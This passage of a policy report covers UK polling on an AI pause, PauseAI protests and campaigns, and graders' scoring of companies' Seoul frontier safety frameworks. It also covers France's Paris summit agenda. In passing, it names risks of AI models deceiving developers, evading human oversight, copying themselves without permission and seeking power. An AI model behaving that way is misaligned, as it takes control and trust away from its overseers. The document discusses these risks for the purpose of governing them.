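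The British government's own survey, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* (2023), polled nine countries before the summit and found widespread support for safety testing, which the government was about to offer. Each sponsor found support for its own policy. The results are compatible, because a person can favour both testing and a ban, but neither shows which one the public would choose.

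ControlAI was more open about its methods before the Paris summit. Its *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports that YouGov questioned 2,344 adults online on 16 and 17 January 2025 and weighted the answers to represent the British population. Random error in a sample that size is only about two percentage points, so the wording of the questions matters much more. The poll found that 73% favoured halting the quick development of superintelligence and 60% favoured prohibiting AI that is smarter than humans. The 60% figure matches the 2023 result for a treaty, but the proposals differ, so the match can't show that opinion stayed the same.

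Together, the polls are decent evidence that British voters would not punish a government for regulating AI, but they are little evidence of how much voters care. In October 2023, while ControlAI was reporting 60% support for a treaty, a British petition for a worldwide moratorium had 48 signatures.

### The protests before Seoul and Paris

PauseAI held protests on 13 May 2024, eight days before the Seoul summit. The group wanted to convince ministers, some of whom did not plan to attend, to go to the summit and start negotiating a treaty on a pause.

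*Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (Gordon, 2024) and PauseAI both report that these protests took place in 13 countries, while DailyAI counts 14 cities. Both numbers can be right if one country had protests in two cities. This was probably the United States, since DailyAI names New York and an early version of PauseAI's (2024) announcement lists San Francisco.

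In London, about 20 people stood outside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and chanted "stop the race, it's not safe". Some also raised labour concerns. Tara Steele, a freelance writer, told Gordon that demand for freelance writing had fallen sharply since ChatGPT came out, but that fear of more dangerous future models was the main reason for protesting. Gideon Futerman, an Oxford student, accused AI companies of mistreating workers and stealing other people's work.

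The request about attendance seems to have failed, since Semafor noted that many countries and officials were missing from Seoul. Governments did not begin treaty talks either. PauseAI was unimpressed by the companies' new safety commitments, saying that companies had ignored earlier voluntary promises.

PauseAI's requests for Paris were more basic because France had made safety only a small part of the programme. In *Next International Protest*, PauseAI asked organisers and delegates to make safety the focus of the summit, work on treaties, plan international bodies to enforce them, and share good practice. Vinje (2025) promoted a petition to the organisers and national delegations with the same request about the summit's focus.

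The announcement lists 18 cities in 16 countries for 7 to 11 February 2025, from Paris and New York to Kinshasa and N'Djaména. It's unclear how many of these protests took place, since details for Zürich and Milan were still missing. PauseAI also later named Kenya as a participant, although no Kenyan city is on the list. In London, around 20 people met in Parliament Square on the Sunday before the summit to call for an "AI Pause Treaty", according to Jones. Miller wanted Britain, with its large AI safety institute, to lead internationally, but the Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, did not go to Paris, and by then the wording of the Paris statement was final.

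### Disagreement over tactics

Campaigners for a pause differ over how to get one, though more in their choice of methods than in open argument. *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever* argues that money and research can't replace turning up in person, because people instinctively understand a protest. ControlAI put its effort into polls and the press. Campaign for AI Safety bought billboards, answered official consultations and ran a student competition to draft a moratorium treaty. The London protests before the Seoul and Paris summits drew about 20 people each, which gives some support to sceptics of street protest.

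Protesters also have to decide how broad their movement should be. In February 2026, PauseAI marched past the London offices of several AI companies with Pull the Plug, a group that campaigns against the harm AI already does. "We do not agree on everything," PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the crowd, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. He listed safety, labour, democracy and art among their concerns and said they had all reached the same conclusion, "slow down". A coalition like this can unite the two camps, but "slow down" is a much vaguer demand than a treaty on training runs.

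PauseAI has also changed its approach. It once described a summit as the only way to achieve a pause, but in June 2025 it gathered outside Google DeepMind for what it called its biggest protest yet, over promises the company had made at the Seoul summit. For the 2026 march, PauseAI wrote that the first step towards a treaty was for the heads of the three leading AI companies to support a pause in principle. It counted Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as the first success, "just two years after PauseAI first called for" such support.

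PauseAI makes the same argument from timing about Bletchley. It fits a little better here, because PauseAI had asked companies for exactly this kind of support in November 2023. But Hassabis's support, as PauseAI describes it, applies only if every other company and country stops at the same time and independent auditors confirm it, so he could give it without slowing any work at Google DeepMind.

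## Tracking the safety promises companies made at Seoul

At the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to publish policies on the severe risks of their most capable models before governments met again in Paris. Nobody had the power to enforce the promise, so campaigners and researchers graded how well the companies kept it. Most of the companies published something, but few covered everything they had promised, and they left many of the hardest decisions for later. There is little evidence that poor grades made any company tighten its policy, and several leading developers have since loosened theirs.

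### What the companies promised

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in an online archive of AI policy documents, lists 16 signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Zhipu is Chinese, although China's government signed neither of the Seoul declarations. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that 01.AI, Magic, Minimax and NVIDIA joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, bringing the total to 20.

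Each company promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the Paris summit. Eight numbered paragraphs set out what the companies had to do:

1. Assess a model's risks before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, and explain how it chose them.
3. Describe how it will keep risks below the thresholds, for example by changing the model's behaviour or protecting its weights from theft.
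4. Say what it will do if a model reaches a threshold.
5. Keep improving its methods.
6. Give named roles and enough resources to the people who carry out the work.
7. Tell the public how it is keeping these promises.
8. Explain how, if at all, governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in checking its models and its framework.

The strictest promise, in the fourth paragraph, commits a company "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risks below its thresholds.

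Each company, however, set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had reached them. It could withhold information that would increase the risk or reveal too much of commercial value. It could also later change its approach to anything in the eight paragraphs, including the promise not to develop or deploy, if it explained the reasons in public. The text calls the commitments voluntary and mentions no inspector, penalty or complaints procedure. The UK government announced that governments had separately agreed to work on shared risk thresholds, but that agreement gave them no power over the companies.

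Outsiders could still check whether companies met the deadline and whether their thresholds were clear enough. The text's definitions require that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". A company that promised to stop at an "unacceptable" level of risk without describing that level would not meet this requirement.

### The Midas Project's tracker

The Midas Project, an American non-profit that monitors technology companies, published its Seoul Commitment Tracker when the deadline passed in February 2025. The group gave the companies letter grades for the quality of their written policies and, where there was evidence, for how they had implemented them. On 19 February, The Midas Project (2025) reported that ten of the 16 original signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six organisations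 received an F.

The ten included Mistral AI, Meta and xAI. Meta had published a framework a week before the deadline, and xAI had released a draft that month, so publishing a document was not enough to pass. The Midas Project credited companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing dangers that safety researchers take seriously, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers.

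It also found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company. This is hard to reconcile with its count, which implies that six companies had fulfilled every component. If nobody can tell when a model has crossed a threshold, the company has not done what the Seoul text requires. On a strict reading, perhaps no company kept the whole promise.

The Midas Project's announcement doesn't give the criteria behind the grades, but refers readers to the tracker for each company's details. Each grade also combines the quality of a company's policy with its conduct, so a C could mean a good policy that the company ignored or a mediocre one that it followed. The grades were useful mainly as publicity. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technology, cited the tracker in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*.

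### SaferAI's study of twelve frameworks

SaferAI, the French group that rates how AI companies manage risk, published its first ratings in October 2024, using everything the companies had made public. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) based a later and much more detailed study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, only on the companies' safety frameworks, arguing that a framework is a lasting commitment, whereas a research paper may describe something a company did once. The change made comparisons between companies fairer, but it also means the old and new scores can't be compared to see whether a company has improved.

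The researchers applied 65 criteria to 12 frameworks. They took the criteria from a proposal that adapts practices in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries to AI. The criteria belong to four groups, each worth a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification covers how a company finds dangers and works out how they could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company accepts and how it measures whether a model is within that limit.
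- Risk treatment covers security, safeguards against misuse, protection against loss of control, and later checks that these measures still work.
- Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them, and what the company tells outsiders.

Each criterion gets a score of 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. A framework gets 0% if it does not mention the practice. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed all 780 scores.

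| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
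| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

The median total was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. Some of the best practices came from smaller companies. The leading companies may have something to learn from them, or it may be easier to promise strict measures when your models aren't yet dangerous enough to need them.

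One of the frameworks' main weaknesses was in searching for unknown dangers. Nine of the 12 scored 0% on this, and none scored more than 10%. The companies mostly prepared for a fixed list of threats, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

The frameworks were also weak at defining how much risk a company would accept. OpenAI described severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For misuse, xAI put the figures at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion. But neither company said how high a probability of such a disaster it would tolerate, so the frameworks don't distinguish a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-ten chance, though the two call for very different decisions. Many thresholds were also vague. For instance, companies promised to act when a model gave an attacker "meaningful uplift", without specifying how much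 help counted as meaningful.

The frameworks were weakest on loss of control, where the median score for protective measures was 6%. Companies mostly described research they hoped to do. This may accurately reflect the science, since nobody knows how to guarantee control over a much more capable system, but it is still a serious gap in policies that are supposed to explain when a company would stop.

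Several companies also tied their standards to those of their competitors, so one careless developer could lead them all to lower their standards. Meta's highest threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so a rival's release of an equally dangerous model could take Meta's below the threshold. Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor had released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent protection, but promised to press the US government for regulation if it did so.

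The study found little independent oversight either. Only Anthropic had a dedicated executive for AI risk, and seven of the 12 companies scored 0% for internal audits. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

### How Anthropic got 34%

SaferAI published every score and weight, so anyone can repeat the calculation. It assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. Anthropic's score for risk identification has three parts.

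On known risks, Anthropic got 50% for covering the main dangers in the research literature and 25% for explaining why it had left others out. The two scores count equally, for an average of 37.5%. It got 0% for unknown risks. The remaining part is risk modelling, or working out step by step how a model's abilities could lead to a disaster. Anthropic got 25% for publishing its risk models, 21.25% for its method and 50% for having outsiders check the models. Weighted at 40%, 40% and 20%, these scores give 28.5% for risk modelling.

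| Part of risk identification | Weight | Anthropic's score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known risks | 40% | 37.5% | 15.0 |
| Unknown risks | 20% | 0% | 0.0 |
| Risk modelling | 40% | 28.5% | 11.4 |
| Total | 100% | | 26.4 |

The same procedure gives Anthropic 21% for risk analysis, 41% for treatment and 49% for governance. With risk identification rounded to 26%, the four scores average 34.25%, which SaferAI reports as 34%.

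By the same calculation, if Anthropic added a thorough process for finding unknown risks and got 75% for it, its risk identification score would rise by 15 points and its total by just under four. The company could get those points by describing the process well, whether or not it followed the description. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they checked whether a promise was in the framework, but could not tell whether the company kept it or whether the process worked.

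### Why the counts of compliance differ

The share of companies that kept the promise they made at Seoul varies widely depending on whether the test is publishing a framework, including every promised element in it, or managing risk well.

| Question | Result | Assessed by |
|---|---|---|
| Had the company published a framework? | 12 of 20 signatories, December 2025 | METR |
| Had it fulfilled every part of the promise? | 6 of the 16 original signatories, February 2025 | The Midas Project |
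| Did the framework describe good risk management? | Scores from 8% to 34% | SaferAI |

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised how it already governed AI, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR counted neither among the 12 signatories with frameworks, but a more generous count could reach 14.

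METR also compared the contents of the 12 frameworks without grading them. All 12 describe safeguards for released models, but only nine contain thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Eight give conditions for halting development and nine for halting deployment. Only those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI give both. The companies had promised at Seoul not to "develop or deploy" a model they could not make safe, so half of the frameworks leave out at least part of the most important promise.

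METR's comparison also doesn't measure how firm a company's conditions for halting are. METR credits Google DeepMind with conditions for halting both development and deployment, while SaferAI gave the company 10% for its policy on stopping. The two also disagree about xAI. METR found no condition for halting development in its framework, whereas SaferAI gave xAI 50% for its policy on stopping, the joint highest score. Yet SaferAI itself calls that policy "heavily hedged", because xAI says only that it "may" shut a system down. Even with detailed criteria, these assessments depend heavily on how researchers interpret a company's wording.

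METR's December 2025 count seems to be the latest to cover all 20 signatories, so the number for late 2026 is uncertain. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Mistral an F for its safety framework and Z.ai, the new name of Zhipu AI, a D-. Those grades suggest that neither company had published a strong framework by July 2026, but they don't rule out a very weak one.

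The number of frameworks has grown since Seoul. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three policies. Much of the growth since then was due to the deadline for publishing them, since companies such as Meta published shortly before it. No group had graded the companies on their Seoul promises by then, so grading did not cause that rush.

### The campaign over Gemini 2.5 Pro

PauseAI chose one company and one model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had released the model on 25 March 2025 without a report on its safety tests. Two weeks later, Fortune (2025) asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested it. Google did not answer, although it had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute.

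Google said it had not published a safety report because the release was "experimental". Tulsee Doshi, who led the product, said on 3 April that Google had already run safety tests and would publish the results when the model went into full production. But according to TIME, the company had opened the model to all its free users days earlier. Twenty-two days after the release, Google published an eight-page document on the model with only a short section on safety. On 28 April it published a 17-page report on the tests, which concluded that the model had become significantly better at tasks such as hacking but was not yet dangerous.

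The full report had been public for weeks when PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office in June. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) says that experts who looked for the testing report in March found "No external evaluation. No transparency report. Just silence."

On 29 August, PauseAI's British branch published an open letter signed by 60 members of the UK Parliament, including the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital-rights campaigner Baroness Kidron. The signatories accused Google DeepMind of breaking AI safety commitments. They wanted Google to explain what it counted as deployment, clarify how it worked with government testers, and set a timetable for future safety reports, according to MLex's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers* (2025). Nolan (2025) also reported the accusation for Fortune in *British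 lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*.

Google denied the accusation. "We're fulfilling our public commitments, including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments," a spokesperson told TIME. The company said the British institute and other outside testers had examined the model, and named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It acknowledged that the institute had received the model only after its release.

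The Seoul text supports PauseAI's complaint about secrecy better than its complaints about delay and government access. The text sets no deadline for reporting on an individual model, so the delay broke the spirit of the promise more clearly than its wording. It also doesn't require a company to give its model to a government before release, since companies need to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". Companies did promise to explain how outsiders took part in checking their models, but Google's April report mentioned outside testers without naming them, and Google named them only when a journalist asked about the letter. PauseAI went too far in claiming there had been no external evaluation, although Google's reply doesn't establish that any took place before the release.

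xAI had done worse than Google. When the letter came out, the company had still published no safety report for Grok 4, a model it had released in July. OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish a report on its Deep Research tool, as long as Google took to publish its first document. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI's British branch, told TIME that the group had chosen Google because it was nearby. That made sense for a campaign in the British Parliament, but it means the letter is not evidence that Google kept its promises less well than its rivals. Miller argued that the case showed voluntary commitments "are just not working" and that Britain needed real regulation.

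### Do the results depend on who chose the criteria?

A company with a low score can object that the graders also set the criteria. Siméon Campos and Henry Papadatos of SaferAI helped write both the study and the earlier paper that supplied its criteria. SaferAI also contributed to G42's framework, which came third. The researchers disclose this contribution in a footnote, but it would have been better to leave G42 out of the ranking or have somebody else score it.

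The rankings depend on the criteria. Anthropic leads OpenAI by about one point and would lose 1.25 points if its score for covering known risks fell from 50% to 25%. If governance counted for less than about a fifth of the total instead of a quarter, OpenAI would come first. If governance didn't count at all, G42 would fall behind Meta and Google DeepMind. Other graders also disagree with SaferAI about individual companies. AI Lab Watch, an independent scorecard that covers a company's wider conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead because Meta's framework contained firmer promises.

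The low scores are harder to blame on the weights. No company scored more than 49% in any of the four groups, so no weighting could raise a total above that. A critic would have to reject the criteria themselves. There is a reasonable case for doing so, because the criteria come from industries with decades of experience, and Stelling and colleagues call them an "aspirational benchmark". Some also go beyond the Seoul commitments, so a company can fail to meet them without breaking its promises. For example, the commitments don't require a board committee on risk or a dedicated executive.

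The criticism that the thresholds are vague is the hardest to dismiss. The Midas Project and SaferAI reached it separately, and the requirement comes from a text the companies signed. Both groups want strict rules for advanced AI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if one of them were sceptical of such rules. But readers can check the wording of the thresholds themselves.

### Whether any company changed its policy

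G42 is the clearest case of outside influence, because SaferAI helped with its framework before publication. G42's promises include yearly external audits and a management committee for AI risk, and it was the only company that fully described such a committee. It's unclear which of these ideas came from SaferAI. The example suggests that helping to draft a policy may work better than grading it afterwards, though a grader who helps with the draft also has an interest in the result.

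Companies that revised their frameworks after the Midas Project's grades often weakened them. In February 2025 xAI had promised to let outside experts test its safeguards, but in August it said only that it "may" give such experts fuller versions of what it published. It also dropped specific capability thresholds that had been in its draft, including one for cyberattacks that Grok 4 had already exceeded. Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its framework on 22 September, less than four weeks after the parliamentarians' letter. The new version no longer named the internal councils that oversee the company's decisions, made some thresholds less precise, and allowed the company to consider how much risk a model added compared with competitors' models. Google DeepMind still did not commit to publishing its test results, and Google did not give the letter's signatories the timetable they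 wanted.

Anthropic, which had the best grades from both the Midas Project and SaferAI, made the most significant change in February 2026, when it removed its promise to pause on its own if it could not make a model safe. It has since revised its safety policy several more times, and METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.4 as the newest. Anthropic explained the February change at length, which Stelling and colleagues contrast with the unexplained revisions at xAI and Google DeepMind. The Seoul text permits changes that a company explains, so Anthropic can argue that it kept to the commitments even though it dropped a promise close to the strictest one in them.

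In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute concluded that even the leading companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, were backing away from earlier commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything lasting. Some of the changes may reflect what companies learned from trying to apply their policies, and a company can improve its internal safety work while publishing less about it. Without independent audits, outsiders can't tell whether either has happened.

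Legislators have since given safety frameworks some of the legal force they lacked at Seoul. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send their frameworks to EU regulators. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it, although it's not yet clear what would count as a violation. A company that can be fined for breaking its own rules also has a reason to promise less. Anthropic published a separate "compliance" framework in December 2025, but Stelling and colleagues assessed its voluntary policy instead because that policy was more comprehensive.

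## The French campaign against the turn from safety to "action"

In a statement at the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 countries, including France, and the European Union said they planned to develop proposals for shared risk thresholds before the next summit. France hosted that next summit in Paris, but it was mostly about public services, work, culture and investment, and thresholds came up only at a side event. Two small French groups, SaferAI and CeSIA, wanted governments to keep working on catastrophic risks. They had good access to officials, but there is no sign that they changed the main programme. The organisers had sound reasons for a broader summit, but they could have broadened it without neglecting the thresholds.

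### What governments planned in Seoul

Ministers in Seoul planned to identify the thresholds at which the level of risk from frontier AI would be severe without appropriate mitigations, according to the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) in "The World and Japan" Database. They planned to work with companies, civil society and academics, and hoped to develop "proposals for consideration" before the French summit.

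The ministers also described two kinds of severe risk. A model might meaningfully help non-state groups with chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

The UK government announced that countries were "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds", which made the plan sound firmer than it was. Ministers had stated an ambition to produce proposals that other governments would only have had to consider. Their statement didn't make any country responsible for a first draft. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement, as MLex (2024) reported.

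Nobody had promised to adopt thresholds in Paris, so France did not break a promise. But campaigners could reasonably expect governments to arrive with some proposals.

### How France changed the agenda

Soon after Bletchley, President Emmanuel Macron decided to host a summit. Early in 2024 he chose Anne Bouverot as his special envoy to organise it, evidently because he wanted someone who knew the industry. Bouverot has a doctorate in AI and had run a global association of mobile phone operators and a French facial-recognition company. At the time she was co-chairing a government commission on how France could become a leader in AI.

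Ministers in Seoul were already calling the next meeting the "AI Action Summit" when they planned the threshold work. CSIS interprets "action" as the adoption of AI, and thinks Macron wanted to convey optimism and opportunity instead of risk management.

Safety was not one of the summit's five themes, but it had a working group within the theme of trust in AI. Agnès Delaborde of LNE, the French national laboratory for measurement and testing, chaired the group. Other public bodies also worked on risk under this theme. The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, presented several months of work on AI and cybersecurity with French and foreign partners, according to its *Sommet pour l’action sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2025). But the summit's agenda did not mention the possibility that an AI system could escape human control, one of the two dangers the ministers had described in Seoul.

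Investment became much more prominent. On 5 February 2025, five days before the summit opened, Bouverot answered questions from the foreign affairs committee of the French parliament's lower house. One deputy asked whether France could hope for anything on the scale of Stargate, an American project to invest $500 billion in AI, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025). France soon announced that it had secured commitments of more than €109 billion over the next few years. CSIS considers the long guest list helpful for attracting this money, though it made agreement between governments harder. A host courting AI investors also has little reason to use a two-day summit to discuss when companies should stop building their models.

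The committee hearing shows how little the campaign for safety had reached French politicians. Besides the chair, 20 deputies asked questions, on subjects including energy, jobs, racism, child abuse, digital sovereignty and underpaid data workers in Kenya and Madagascar. None asked about losing control of AI or about the thresholds. Bouverot spoke alongside a lobbyist for Google and an adviser from the foreign ministry, and no one from a civil-society group spoke.

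### SaferAI and CeSIA

Siméon Campos founded SaferAI and also works as a technical expert for international and European standards bodies (OECD, *Siméon Campos*). SaferAI's managing director, Henry Papadatos, has contributed to work on the EU's AI Act and to a G7 process on AI (OECD, *Henry Papadatos*).

CeSIA, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, was 11 months old when the Paris summit opened. When it introduced itself to other safety researchers, it reported having eight employees and three freelancers in its first year. Its funders included Longview Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, the German donation platform Effektiv Spenden and a Swedish foundation. The European Commission's Erasmus+ programme also paid for some of the training camps CeSIA's founders had started. The questions critics asked at Bletchley about the funding of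 catastrophic-risk groups also apply to CeSIA, although its budget for influencing a government was clearly tiny compared with Google's.

SaferAI and CeSIA share a background. Campos helped found EffiSciences, a French group that trains people in responsible AI, and also advised CeSIA. CeSIA's director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, led EffiSciences' AI safety unit until 2024. When the two groups make the same argument, it is therefore closer to one opinion than to two independent ones.

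### Work inside the official process

Before the summit, CeSIA took part in a consultation run in partnership with the French presidency, according to *Launch of an Open Consultation to Engage Citizens, Academics, and Civil Society*. CeSIA says the final report cited its contribution 11 times, which is a lot for a new organisation when over 200 experts and organisations took part.

The consultation also produced results that suited CeSIA. According to The Future Society, one of its five priorities was shared standards for safe AI, including "clear thresholds for oversight" and a public report card on companies' commitments. It's impossible to tell how much of this came from CeSIA, since other groups wanted thresholds too. In its *Policy Recommendations for the AI Action Summit*, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, asked governments to adopt interim thresholds. The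 organisers left clear thresholds out of the main programme even though the summit's own consultation had recommended them.

CeSIA worked with French public bodies outside the consultation as well. It advised the government on setting up a national centre for evaluating AI, had close links with LNE, and invited the cybersecurity agency and the data-protection authority to its round tables alongside companies such as Mistral AI, France's leading AI developer. It also worked with the OECD on how to set numerical thresholds.

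In 2024, CeSIA and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) helped organise a symposium at Sorbonne University with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Delaborde, from the summit's safety working group, was on the panel. According to CeSIA, all the panellists were interested in "red lines", things no AI system may do under any circumstances. So the official responsible for safety at the summit had heard the campaigners' case in person, and may well have agreed with part of it.

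The organisers also recognised CeSIA's round tables in January and February 2025 as an official side event. Segerie (2026) lists an official event that CeSIA hosted with the UN, METR and the British research centre GovAI, as well as two presentations at the French Senate, one in front of the minister for AI.

Most of this evidence comes from CeSIA's own announcement and Segerie's CV, and people write both kinds of document to impress. Even if all of it is accurate, it shows access more than influence. CeSIA could talk to the officials who dealt with safety, but those officials worked on one part of one theme. CeSIA had much less contact with the people who decided the summit's purpose.

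### Public opposition before the summit

CeSIA campaigned publicly at the same time. It published an opinion article, with Bengio's support, arguing that it was urgent to define red lines for AI. It also advised or gave interviews to nine French YouTubers, and one of their videos got more than three million views in a month. CeSIA estimated that this was almost 10% of French YouTube users. That figure is too high because it counts every view as a different person in France, but few campaigns on such a technical subject reach an audience of that size.

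CeSIA and the French government disagreed most seriously about open models. CeSIA worried about France's strong support for them because criminals could misuse a powerful open model and nobody could control it after its release. Bouverot told deputies that France was counting on open source and its own talent to catch up with the United States and China. She cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had just released a cheap and capable open model, as proof that newcomers could compete this way.

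International thresholds could have restricted such releases, so the dispute over the summit's agenda was partly about French industrial policy. A campaign group with eight employees was unlikely to change that policy in a few months.

### The commentary by Campos and Touzet

After the summit, Campos and his colleague Chloé Touzet published SaferAI's most detailed public criticism in *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. By "winter" they meant a period in which governments lose interest in AI safety. They called the summit a successful fundraiser and "a setback for global AI risk management".

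The first of Campos and Touzet's two main complaints about the programme was that France had "sidelined" the roughly 100 scientists behind the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led, while banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction". This fairly describes the programme's emphasis but is a little too strong. The report came out about a week before the summit, and the UK government, whose officials supported the work, says the scientists presented it there. According to CSIS, Bengio seemed to be at every side event.

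The second complaint was that the summit programme "excluded follow-up" from the companies that had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. CSIS broadly agrees. It found that many of the companies had kept their promise, but that none presented a framework at the summit and they instead used the stage to promote new products. It is less clear whether France kept the subject off the programme, the companies preferred to avoid it, or both. Google DeepMind and Meta did send staff to discuss their thresholds at an official side event three days before the leaders arrived.

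Campos and Touzet thought the timing was especially bad because an investment race was starting. Besides Stargate and the French commitments, they listed $137 billion from the Bank of China and large new programmes from European companies and the European Commission. They argued that the race would increase the risks just as governments were paying less attention to them.

They also found some hope in the progress that researchers at the side events had made on managing AI risk, and in the first drafts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They thought Britain's refusal to sign the Paris statement might mean it would defend the legacy of Bletchley, and from this they imagined a British and European "risk management bloc" whose members would compete as "safe AI champions". That was optimistic, given that Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days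 after the summit.

### The nuclear precedent

Campos and Touzet suggested two ways to restore international cooperation. The first was the two-track structure that Velasco and colleagues had proposed before the summit, which would give frontier AI its own track. If that failed, governments might need a new forum, an option Campos and Touzet discussed in light of the history of nuclear power.

In 1955, a conference in Geneva brought together technical experts from rival governments to share knowledge about the safe civilian use of nuclear energy. According to Campos and Touzet, the conference drew attention to nuclear safety and led to an international forum for nuclear governance during the Cold War. They reason that experts from hostile countries can talk productively about benefits they all want, and then move on to risks, including military ones.

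The precedent is weaker than they suggest. President Eisenhower had proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, so the idea was older than the conference. Governments also owned nearly all the relevant technology in 1955, whereas a modern equivalent would need the cooperation of private companies, which have commercial secrets to protect and could lose customers by slowing down.

The precedent also partly supports the French organisers. If discussing civilian benefits gets rivals to talk, then a summit about health, climate and public services might be a reasonable first step towards managing the risks. China signed the Paris statement after staying out of both Seoul declarations. Campos and Touzet could reply that Geneva worked because technical experts dominated it, whereas leaders and investors got most of the attention in Paris.

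The apparent growth in support for the two-track plan came largely from a small group of people who knew each other well. FLI had also recommended the plan four days before the leaders met, but staff of both FLI and CeSIA had helped to write the memo by Velasco and colleagues.

### The Future of Life Institute's recommendations

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) sent Macron and Bouverot its *FLI Interim Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* on 26 November 2024, about 11 weeks before the summit. The paper begins with a review of progress since Bletchley, including British testing of new models, the interim version of the scientific report, companies' safety commitments and the EU's AI Act, which took effect in August 2024. FLI also welcomes a UN agreement on digital cooperation and the first meeting of the network of national AI safety institutes, held in San Francisco in November.

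The review is incomplete as an audit because it lists only good news. It leaves out the threshold plan that ministers had agreed to in Seoul, although they had only 11 weeks left to produce their proposals. It also gives a tidier account of FLI's aims for Bletchley than FLI gave at the time. FLI recalled asking for a common understanding of the risks, recognition that they were global, and a unified response, but in 2023 its third aim had been urgent government intervention, including binding law.

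The tone of the review may have been tactical, since FLI was asking favours of a host who disliked gloomy talk about AI. FLI's requests were also milder than its draft declaration for Bletchley. It wanted three additions to the programme:

- a session in which independent experts would discuss how likely a loss of control was and how to prevent it
- a live demonstration of a dangerous capability, such as persuading voters before an election
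- a joint test of one advanced model by safety institutes from two countries, for example Britain and Japan, so that participants could compare their methods

FLI also wanted France to give Chinese experts time in the ministers' session to present their research and their country's plans for safety oversight. It argued that other governments knew much less about Chinese work than about American work, and that no solution could be global without both China and the United States.

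Its most ambitious request was for governments to set red lines on five dangers: AI systems that copy or improve themselves, seek power, help to develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks or deceive people. Unlike a threshold, which marks the point at which a model needs more safeguards, a red line prohibits something however good the safeguards are. FLI believed that experts from China and the West already largely agreed on these five.

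The table below compares some of FLI's requests with what happened.

| Request to France | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A session on loss of control | A subject at side events, but absent from the summit's agenda |
| Companies submit their safety frameworks well before the summit, and France publishes them | Many companies published frameworks, several of them shortly before the deadline, but none presented one at the summit |
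| Red lines on five dangers | Nothing |
| An independent foundation for AI in the public interest | France and its partners launched a public-interest AI platform |
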